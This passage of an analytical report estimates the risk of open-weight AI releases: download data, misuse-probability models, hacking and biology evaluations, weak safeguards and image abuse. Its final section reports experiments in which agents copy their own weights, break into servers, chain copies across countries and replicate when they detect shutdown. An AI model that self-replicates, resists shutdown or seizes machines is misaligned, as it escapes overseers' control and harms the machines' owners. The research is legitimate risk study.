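A download brings the weights to a new place, so it looks like the natural equivalent of an arriving seed or beetle. It is also the unit with the most data. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month, or about 100,000 times a day.

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models on the same site. Between March 2025 and March 2026, cumulative downloads rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion for Chinese models and from 177 million to 723 million for US models. That is an average of about 88 million downloads a month for Chinese models and 46 million for US ones, though the pace was much higher by the end. In February 2026 alone, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, compared with 71.2 million for eight other leading developers combined.

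Later figures are higher. The Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), cites Hugging Face data showing about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads so far in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. If these totals cover January to July, Qwen averaged about 290 million downloads a month, and Google and Meta together averaged about 92 million.

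A reported figure of 328 million downloads of Chinese models in August 2026 has no confirmed original source. It may come from Interconnects' public dashboard, which updates downloads by country every day. The figure is plausible given Qwen's average in the preceding months, but that doesn't establish its source or which models it includes.

Other totals are no easier to compare. Fortune reported that Qwen was downloaded 3 billion times in six months, whereas CCPIT gives 3 billion as Qwen's cumulative total across all platforms. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a government claim that Chinese open-source models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times by July. That is almost nine times what Lambert and Brand had counted up to March. Four months of growth at the recent pace would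 explain only a small part of the difference, so the government presumably included more kinds of model, more websites or both.

Hugging Face registers a download whenever a person or a program requests a model's files, so none of these numbers measures how many people use a model. Many software teams run automatic tests that download a model again each time. A team whose tests do this 50 times a day adds about 1,500 downloads a month without adding a user. Lambert and Brand warn that bots and repeated requests inflate the totals, particularly for small models. AI agents may be adding to the problem. *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (baeke.info, 2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year analysis, mentions coding agents as an emerging source of traffic on Hugging Face.

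Download counts also miss a great deal of copying. A company can download a model once, store it on its own network and run it on a thousand servers. Someone can pass it to a friend on a portable drive. Cloud services keep their own copies, and other websites, such as China's ModelScope, distribute the same models without affecting Hugging Face's count. The errors run in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. The ratio of users to downloads probably differs greatly between a small model that programmers use for testing and a large one that companies install once.

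Lambert and Brand find that other measures of use correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. Downloads are therefore good evidence of which countries and developers are gaining ground, but 3 million downloads doesn't mean 3 million users.

Download counts are also a poor measure of capability. Among Hugging Face models of known size, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, while models with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. Size is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but most downloads are of models far smaller than the leading ones. In Lambert and Brand's data, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

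### Installations and agents

An installation is a copy that somebody has loaded onto a machine and can use. It is more like a living animal in a particular habitat than a download is, because it can have effects, and those effects depend on its surroundings. For example, one installation may answer schoolchildren's questions behind a filter, while another may have internet access and permission to run programs, with no filter.

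Some downloads can never become installations. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* gives the example of Kimi K3, whose weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. The software foundation Mozilla, whose report the article covers, lists a set-up with at least 64 specialised chips for running the model and says most people who hold it cannot run it. A single installation can also serve thousands of people who have never downloaded anything. This happens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. By Mozilla's count, eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models in August 2026 were open-weight.

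OpenRouter's traffic also shows how far use can diverge from total downloads. In Lambert and Brand's data, Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, about half as many as Qwen. Yet Llama's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most popular open models each month, so some people may still have been using Llama there. The traffic data also exclude everyone who runs a model on their own equipment.

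Researchers can find installations by scanning the internet for model servers that answer requests from anyone. The scan gives at best a minimum number of machines, because it misses every server behind a firewall and every offline computer. It can also miscount, since one machine may appear under several addresses over time and one address may lead to many machines. Download statistics can't show how many installations the scan missed, because they record only requests for files, not what happens afterwards.

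Agents are even harder to count. One installation can start a thousand agents and stop them all within hours, so the total depends on when someone counts. A running agent would most resemble an introduced animal if it could keep itself running and start more copies. An agent that stops when its user closes the program is better treated as a use of the installation than as a separate introduction.

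### Why a million copies are not a million trials

Every exact copy of a model has the same abilities and flaws. If the model cannot help anyone carry out a certain attack, a million copies cannot either, given the same tools. A prompt that gets past the safeguards on one copy will probably work on every copy with similar settings. Individual answers can vary because most programs choose a model's words partly at random, but all copies draw from the same distribution.

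Most people who use the copies don't want to cause harm, and those who do vary in skill, money and patience. Users' tools and settings differ too. A risk calculation therefore needs one probability for the model, which all users share, and a separate one for each user.

Let q be the chance that a model can cause lasting harm at all. Let r be the chance that one user brings that harm about if the model can cause it. If M people use the model and act independently of one another, the chance that none of them does so with a capable model is (1 − r)^M. The overall risk is

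risk = q × (1 − (1 − r)^M)

The table uses invented values for the chance that the model is capable of lasting harm (q = 0.01, or 1%) and, if it is, the share of users who would cause it (r = 0.00001, or one in 100,000).

| Users (M) | Chance of harm if the model is capable | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.10% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.63% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 1.00% |
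| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 1.00% |

When there are few users, ten times as many means almost ten times the risk. At a million users, the risk is almost at its maximum of 1%, because if the model is capable, at least one of them would almost certainly have used it to cause harm. A second million users adds less than one in two million to the risk. Treating the first million users as independent trials, each with a chance of q × r, or one in ten million, would give a risk of 9.5%.

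The pattern is the same as for the dung beetles whose success depended almost entirely on the site, except that here the introductions share a model and differ in the places it reaches.

The result changes little if the danger comes from a small number of users. Suppose that 999,900 of the million would never cause harm and that each of the other 100 has a 10% chance of doing so with a capable model. The average value of r is still 0.00001, and the overall risk is still about 1%. But if those 100 people share their methods, their chances are no longer independent, because one person's published instructions could make success likely for all the others.

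In this formula, the effect of uncertainty about downloads depends on r. If gpt-oss-120b's 3 million monthly downloads represented 3 million separate users, the invented values would give a risk of 1%. If only one download in a hundred did, there would be 30,000 users and the risk would be 0.26%. An error of a factor of 100 in the number of users therefore changes the risk by a factor of only about four. With a much smaller r, say one in a billion, the risk would stay almost proportional to the number of users even at 3 million, so the same error would change the risk by a factor of almost 100.

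As with any linked outcomes, the ceiling applies only to the chance that harm happens at least once, not to the amount of harm. In the example, if the model is capable, a million users would produce ten harmful uses on average, and two million would produce twenty.

Each new family adds risk that extra copies do not, because it has its own chance of being capable. If 37 families each have a million users and the values of q and r above, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to lasting harm is 1 − 0.99^37, or about 31%. One family with 37 million users would still carry a 1% risk.

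The line between q and r is not perfectly sharp. A model that is harmless today might become dangerous in a few years, once someone has built better tools for it. All its copies could then become dangerous at about the same time, including those downloaded long before. So q should cover everything the model could do with the tools likely to exist during the stated period.

### When a variant counts as a new family

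A variant can be treated as part of the original model's family, adding no new trial, if evidence that the original is harmless would also show that the variant is harmless. If the variant could be dangerous even though the original is not, it should count at least partly as a new family.

Compressing a model so that it runs on cheaper equipment fails this test, since compression generally adds no abilities. It may increase the number of users, and so M, but not q. The same goes for converting the files to a different format. These changes account for many of the repositories on Hugging Face, which is partly why the total of 2.96 million is of so little use for estimating risk.

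Variants without safeguards mostly reveal abilities that the original weights already contained, even though they look more like new arrivals. Anyone with those weights could have made the same change, so a sensible estimate of q for the original already includes that possibility. A ready-made version raises r because users need less time and skill. But thousands of such variants don't add thousands of chances that the underlying model is capable of lasting harm.

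If a group further trains a general model on a large collection of specialist data, and the resulting variant can do work that the original could not, the variant has its own value of q. That value is still related to the original's, because most of the variant's knowledge comes from the original. The amount of new training matters less than whether it produced a dangerous ability that was not already easy to obtain.

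A model's name is an unreliable guide to its ancestry. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Rakuten AI 3.0, which its developer launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. Singapore's Sea-Lion uses Qwen. Counting Rakuten, DeepSeek, Sea-Lion and Qwen as four separate families would count two ancestors twice, unless the later training had added important abilities.

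Open-weight models often share an ancestor. Of 1,845 models that accounts in South Korea published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 864 derived from Qwen and about 271 from Google's Gemma, according to a study cited by Global Times. Worldwide, The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford finding that 63% of new fine-tuned models on the site in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. By February 2026, Qwen alone accounted for 69% of Lambert and Brand's narrower set of derivatives.

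If the 37 families in the example were all variants of five original models, and the later training had added nothing dangerous, the cumulative risk would be about 5% instead of 31%. Even separately trained models are not completely independent, since developers use overlapping data and copy each other's methods.

A very large number of variants could also raise the estimate. Suppose that each of 150,000 variants has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of gaining a dangerous ability that its original lacks. The chance that at least one does so is about 1.5%, more than the 1% chance that the original was dangerous. But most of these variants would have very few users. If a dangerous one had 200 users with the same r as before, the chance that any of them would cause lasting harm would be only 0.2%. This low figure doesn't apply to a variant whose maker built it to cause harm, because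 its first user already intends to do so.

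## What is known about the chance that one release causes lasting harm?

Nobody can yet give a defensible estimate of p for an advanced open-weight model. No one has traced an engineered epidemic or a comparable disaster to a published model, but a few dozen releases without such a disaster are compatible with any p from negligible to several per cent.

Developers can't estimate p from their past releases because they don't know how many people tried to do harm with them or how many succeeded. Once they publish a model, they can't see how people use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, lists this loss of visibility among the risks of open release.

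Testing before release can reveal that a model is dangerous, but current tests "cannot show that it is safe", as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons (quoted in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). A tester who fails to get a working attack plan out of a model may have asked badly, stopped too early or lacked a tool that someone will build later. Developers of closed models also have this problem. After extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

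Zhang's main complaint is that developers seldom say which attackers they are worried about. He proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that is useless to an amateur working for a weekend might save a funded team several months. Two people who read the same test results but imagine different attackers can therefore reach very different values of p without noticing why they disagree.

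### Dividing p into steps

When people cause the harm by using a model, five things have to happen. The model must have the necessary ability, its safeguards must fail, someone must try, an attempt must succeed, and the harm must last. If a, s, t, w and l are the chances of these steps, each one assuming that the earlier steps have happened, then

p = a × s × t × w × l

People are more likely to try something with a model that is known to be good at it, so t should be the chance that someone tries *given* a capable model without working safeguards. Both t and w cover all users over the stated period, so w is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The ability step is q in the earlier formula for users, and the other four steps describe what those users do with that ability. Each kind of harm needs its own calculation because a model may be good at hacking and poor at biology.

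As an invented example, suppose s = 1 (safeguards certainly fail), a = 0.1, t = 0.2, w = 0.05 and l = 0.3. Then p is 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. None of the four guesses looks extreme, and an expert could easily be wrong by a factor of three about each.

| Error in the four guesses | p | Cumulative risk over 100 independent releases |
|---|---|---|
| All three times too high | 0.000004 | 0.04% |
| None | 0.0003 | 3% |
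| All three times too low | 0.024 | 91% |

Errors that all point the same way are unlikely if the guesses are independent. If each guess is typically off by a factor of three, the product is typically off by a factor of about nine, because independent errors partly cancel. But that still leaves a range from 0.3% to 24% for the hundred releases. This is too wide to be usable, though splitting p into steps does show which steps have evidence behind them and which are guesswork.

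### How far open models trail

The best evidence is about what the models can do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared leading open and closed models on hacking tasks. The open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

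The two ends of that range come from different tests. One was a set of 70 short tasks, from exercises a data analyst might manage to problems that need more than ten years' security experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model from five months earlier.

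The other test used simulated company networks. The one AISI describes in detail requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long task. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter. It warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

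The research institute Epoch AI puts the lag in general ability at four months. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists this finding among its references. An earlier Epoch estimate, which Zhang cites, was six months to a year. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with AISI's estimate that the gap is now a matter of months.

Evidence on biology is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology and found it only a few months behind two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February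 2026) in hacking. Three organisations using different tests thus reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2.

A short lag doesn't by itself make the chance of lasting harm from one release large. If the best closed model could not help anyone cause a catastrophe, an open model four months behind couldn't either. Because the lag is short, tests of today's closed models give a rough forecast of what open models may be able to do by next spring. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, but AISI said its results could not predict whether open models would repeat them.

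Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it planned to withhold the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete software attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so their view that the release significantly strengthens attackers deserves some caution. But they quote a CAISI assessment that ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and Z.ai's own decision to delay the weights also supports their view.

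Not every new open model matches the newest closed ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, the largest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below them. The value of *a* differs even between models released only weeks apart, and a single figure for "open-weight models" would hide this variation.

### Why safeguards add little

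Trained refusals are the only one of a closed model's protections that an open-weight model keeps, and people who have the weights can remove the refusals or download a version without them. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight model has such a version.

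Many open-weight models are released with weak safeguards, so there is little to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set it. AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of their simulated tests, whereas the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

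Stronger refusals would help against casual misuse, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted manipulation through prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI also notes that users who host a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist prompts well. For an attacker with some skill and patience, s is therefore close to 1, so the estimate of p has to depend on the other four steps.

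A developer can test a model in the form an attacker might use, without its safeguards and with extra training. OpenAI did so before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model family, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other models, both open and closed.

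The specially trained versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk in both fields. High is the level at which OpenAI's rules require stronger protection. Gpt-oss might increase biological ability slightly compared with existing open models, but the researchers concluded that it would not substantially advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

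Some of the margins were narrow. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that leading Chinese open models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of how human experts would do. The reassuring comparison was therefore with models that were all close to expert level on that test. These scores don't establish whether the models make anyone more dangerous in a laboratory.

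OpenAI's approach assumes that the safeguards are gone instead of guessing s, which suits a model that no one can withdraw after release. It gives only a minimum for what the model can do, because another team with more data or better tools might get more out of it. The conclusion also reflects what was possible in August 2025.

### Who tries, and who would notice

Some people try to misuse AI. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence and security institute, gives three cases from 2026. Google described criminals preparing a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw, and had high confidence that they had used AI to develop the exploit. Anthropic documented growing use of models to write malicious software and steal passwords and data. OpenAI disrupted a network in Cambodia that was using ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud.

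Most documented criminal activity so far has involved closed models, according to RUSI. If criminals prefer closed models even though they can download open ones without safeguards, another open release may add little to what they do. They have reason to prefer closed models, which are usually better and need no special equipment. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which they think concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers.

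Anthropic and OpenAI found their cases by examining activity on their own systems. CBS News describes another case, in which Anthropic discovered that someone had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and reported them. If the same person had run an open model on their own computer, rather than through a hosting company that monitors its customers, probably nobody would have known.

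This effect could be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals misuse closed and open models 1,000 times each, and that investigators discover 10% of the closed cases and 1% of the open ones. The record would then contain 100 closed cases and 10 open ones, so closed models would account for 91% of recorded misuse but only half of actual misuse. Nobody knows the real discovery rates, so we can't infer from the record how criminals divide their efforts between closed and open models.

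Low prices could also change that division by making attacks easier to attempt and repeat. AISI estimates that, at list prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is less capable on such attacks, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude.

### Whether attempts succeed

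A model that performs well on separate tasks may still fail to complete a whole attack. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.2 solved none of the long attack scenarios in one set of tests. It often explored the target successfully or carried out an early stage of the attack, but could not complete the remaining steps. It also solved none of a set of open-ended research problems, though its partial work was relevant to finding real flaws. Irregular still rated its overall hacking ability as close to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but less reliable.

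This evidence soon went out of date. GLM-5.3 appeared about two months after the older model, and when Irregular tested it, it completed 3 of 13 simulated multistage attacks at least once and refused none of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). An estimate of w based on the older model's failures would not have applied to GLM-5.3.

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders, and a model loses nothing by setting off alarms, so success there doesn't establish that an attack would succeed on a real network. The tests of a model working alone also don't measure what happens when a human attacker takes over after the model gets stuck. The first difference makes the tests overestimate real-world success and the second makes them underestimate it, and there is little basis for saying which effect is larger.

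In biology, the best evidence on success is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers assigned them to use either language models or only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

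The trial mainly tested whether the models helped people complete the core sequence of tasks, and it found no evidence that they did. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

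This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot turns a beginner into a competent virologist, and it shows that written tests of laboratory knowledge can be misleading. But the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect on the main outcome. A rough calculation from the nine completions gives a 95% interval for the difference in completion rates from about 9 percentage points lower with models to 6 points higher. At the upper end, models would nearly double the completion rate.

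It also tested mid-2025 models on novices. CAISI assesses GLM-5.2 as about as capable as a closed model from December 2025, so at least one open-weight model is probably already better than anything the participants used. There seems to be no comparable trial with 2026 models. A result for novices is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who would need help with different things and would make better use of it.

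### Harms that have already happened

People have already used open image models on a large scale to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and to make child sexual abuse imagery. No one needs to estimate any of these steps for this class of harm.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two popular websites for image-model variants trained to depict an identifiable person. They found almost 35,000, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the variants, 96% targeted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many had labels or descriptions suggesting that their makers intended them for sexual images. Download counts don't show how many such images people made, but these variants have few uses other than depicting their targets.

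In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, investigated one dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal under UK law. The charity found that offenders favoured open models, which they could run on their own computers without any company seeing what they made. The investigation came about a year after the public release of Stable Diffusion, then the best-known open image model.

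These cases came to light because the images circulate and investigators can find them without access to anyone's computer. That may be why open models appear often in records of image abuse but rarely in records of fraud and hacking, where investigators can seldom tell from the finished email or program which model produced it.

These harms are serious, and they should count as lasting because the victims cannot reverse them and the definition sets no minimum number of victims. Withdrawing the model would not undo them. In August 2024 Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other people already had the files and put them back online. A victim may likewise get an image taken down from one site and find it on another years later. These harms might not count if "lasting harm" meant only damage to society as a whole, which courts, police and website operators can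 limit in these cases.

If these harms count, p was close to 1 for a capable open image model. The model had the ability, its safeguards were easy to remove, many people wanted to misuse it, and making an image took no rare skill. With p that high, calculating the chance of at least one harmful release among many would be pointless. It is more useful to estimate how many people each release harms and how many of them would have been safe without it. The second number measures marginal risk and is hard to estimate. A new image model adds less risk when similar ones are available, but a better one can produce more convincing pictures, or video.

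Closed services can cause the same kind of harm. In January 2026, users of Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. xAI then restricted the feature for everyone at once, which the developer of an open model cannot do, but it acted only after the damage had begun and the public had protested.

Common harms and rare catastrophes therefore need separate values of p. Making a picture takes one person a few seconds, while a biological attack requires materials, laboratory skill and many steps that can fail, so the abuse of image models does not show that an AI-assisted epidemic is likely. Open releases may also have caused lasting harm even though no catastrophe has occurred.

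### How many developers have checked

Tests designed for open release could support a developer's claim that p is low for its own model, but few developers can offer such tests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evaluations of 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They also proposed a set of evaluation approaches suited to such models. One of the 37 families met the first four, and most met none.

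The other developers may still have run safety tests, but Paskov and colleagues object that existing practices mostly suit closed models. For example, a developer may measure how often its model refuses dangerous requests. That rate gives some indication of what users of a closed model will be able to do, but users of an open model can remove the safeguard it measures.

The review also doesn't show that p is high. Some of the families may be too weak to help with anything dangerous, so a missing test matters little for them. But for a capable model, "we have no evidence of serious risk" means much less if the developer never tested the model in the form an attacker would use. Most of the 37 families met none of the criteria, so they can't be counted as 37 safe results.

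Some developers are doing more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model released after RAND's review period, rates the model's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. For biology, the developers compared Beam with twelve other open models, running each automated test three times. They also say that outside evaluations, where available, supported their conclusions.

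Comparing a new model with existing open ones is a reasonable way to measure marginal risk, and OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Over a long series of releases, though, the comparison can miss cumulative risk, because each model that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each improve on the last by 5%, each can truthfully be described as having a limited effect, but together they raise ability by 63%. A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed point, such as what an attacker could do with no AI.

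Government tests make up for some of what developers leave out, but for an open model their timing matters as much as their quality. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 after Moonshot had launched it as an online service but before the planned release of its weights, when a bad result could still have changed the plan. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after Z.ai released the model on 16 June, by which time anyone who wanted the weights could already have downloaded them.

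## Could released models persist and multiply without people running them?

The estimates of p so far cover harm that people cause by using a model. A released model could also cause lasting harm if its copies kept themselves running and started new copies with nobody in charge. This is the closest counterpart to establishment in biology, where a population sustains itself without further arrivals. There is no public record of AI models doing this, but researchers have demonstrated several of the steps it would take.

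### What a lasting population would need

Self-replication means that an AI system copies its own weights or agent program to another machine and starts the copy. One success of this kind is like one animal producing one offspring. A population that lasts would need:

- access to computers that can run the model, which for a capable model usually means servers with specialised chips called GPUs;
- money to rent those computers, or capacity taken without the owner's permission;
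- working copies, each with the weights, the software that runs them, the agent program and the instructions to go on copying (without the instructions, a copy might answer questions but would never reproduce);
- survival of attempts to shut the copies down, and of accidents such as an unpaid bill;
- replacement of lost copies, at least one for one.

Replacement depends on all the other conditions and can be expressed as a single number, R, the average number of working copies that each copy starts before it stops running. If R is 0.8, 100 copies leave 80 successors, those leave 64, and about 11 remain after ten generations. If R is 1.2, 100 copies become about 619 over the same period. Epidemiologists use the same threshold of one to judge whether an outbreak will fade or spread.

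Even when R is above one, a small population can die out by chance. Suppose R is 1.2 and every copy has a constant chance per hour of starting a new copy and a constant chance of failing. The line descending from a single copy then dies out with probability 1/R, or about 83%. If ten copies start out and their lines survive or die out independently, all ten lines die out with probability (1/1.2)^10, or about 16%. With 25 copies, the probability is about 1%.

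Repeated introductions therefore matter a great deal when growth is possible, because each launch is another chance to get through the early losses. When R is below one, every line eventually dies out, however many people launch one. Continued launches can still sustain a population, just as gardeners sustain the meadow plant. If people start 100 copies in each generation and R is 0.8, the population settles at 500. Twenty generations after the launches stop, fewer than six copies remain.

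However, exact copies share the same flaws, so a single security update or reliable detection method could reduce R for the whole population at once. Starting with 25 copies instead of one gives little protection against that.

But a population that has died out can start again because the published files remain, like seeds in the soil during a drought. If R is 0.8 when a model is released and cheaper chips later raise it to 1.2, somebody could launch the same weights again with a better chance of success.

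R may also depend on the number of copies, as the population threshold in *Ecology of AI Agents* implies. If R were 0.8 for ten copies and 1.2 for a thousand, a single launch of a thousand copies could grow, while separate launches of ten would usually fail.

### Experiments with self-replication

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested whether two open-weight models could make working copies of themselves. They put each model in an agent program that let it plan and type commands, told it to replicate itself on the computer it was already using, and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B in 5 of 10. With only 10 trials per model, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 60% to 98% for Qwen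 and 24% to 76% for Llama.

Neither model refused the task. In three trials, Llama never worked out how to do it. For example, it started a dummy server and treated that as the copy's language model. In another failed trial, an agent shut down the server running its own model because it suspected a conflict, which ended the run.

Pan and colleagues also staged two more alarming cases. In one, they added code that detected an attempt to shut the agent down and instructed the agent to replicate first. The original stopped, but a copy survived. In the other, they told an agent to replicate itself and pass the same task to its copy, which also worked. These cases show what someone could set up with these models, but not that a model would resist shutdown without such an instruction.

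The experiment tested only whether the models could make working copies. The researchers supplied the computer, the permission and the electricity, and nobody tried to remove the copies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 follow-up by Pan and others reached 70% success with a smaller, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, again with direct access to the target machine.

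Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research took away that access. They told each agent to break into a named server, install a model and its agent program there, and start the copy. The researchers had built the servers for the test, giving each one simple security flaw and no other defences. The open-weight models copied their own weights. The closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not copy theirs, which stay on company servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

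| Model | Weights copied | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |

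The rate excluding refusals is more relevant to open-weight models, since people can remove their safeguards. But it may be too high, because Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and might not have done as well in those had it complied.

Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but only 19% ended with a working copy of the model. Air and colleagues attribute the failures after the break-in mostly to interrupted file transfers and agents running out of room for their working notes. Better agent programs might fix both problems.

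Success also rose quickly between versions of the closed models. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, compared with 81% for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, was similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. If the same is true of replication, GLM-5.2 may already do considerably better than the Qwen models in the table.

A population also needs the copies to reproduce. When the researchers restarted successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and gave them a new server to attack, 9% of the runs without a refusal produced another working copy, and 6% did at the next step. The servers had different flaws at each step, so the decline does not prove that copies deteriorate. But at these rates, if each copy had only one attempt, a line of copies would get through all three steps about once in a thousand tries.

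In a more realistic demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one prompt at the start, and each copy passed it to the next. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when the researchers stopped it. A single chain shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would.

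### From a success rate to a replacement rate

None of these success rates estimates R, because each run had only one target and so no copy could leave more than one successor. In a real network, R would be roughly the number of suitable machines a copy finds before it stops running, multiplied by its chance of success on each. To replace itself, a copy would need to find just over three suitable machines at a 33% success rate, or about 17 at a 6% rate.

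A model would probably have enough time to multiply before it was detected. Replication took 30 to 60 minutes in the experiments, while Air and colleagues cite a 2024 industry report in which the median organisation took 10 days to detect an intruder. A copy that lasted 10 days could make 240 hour-long attempts. At a 6% success rate, it would leave about 14 successors if it had a fresh and suitable target for every attempt.

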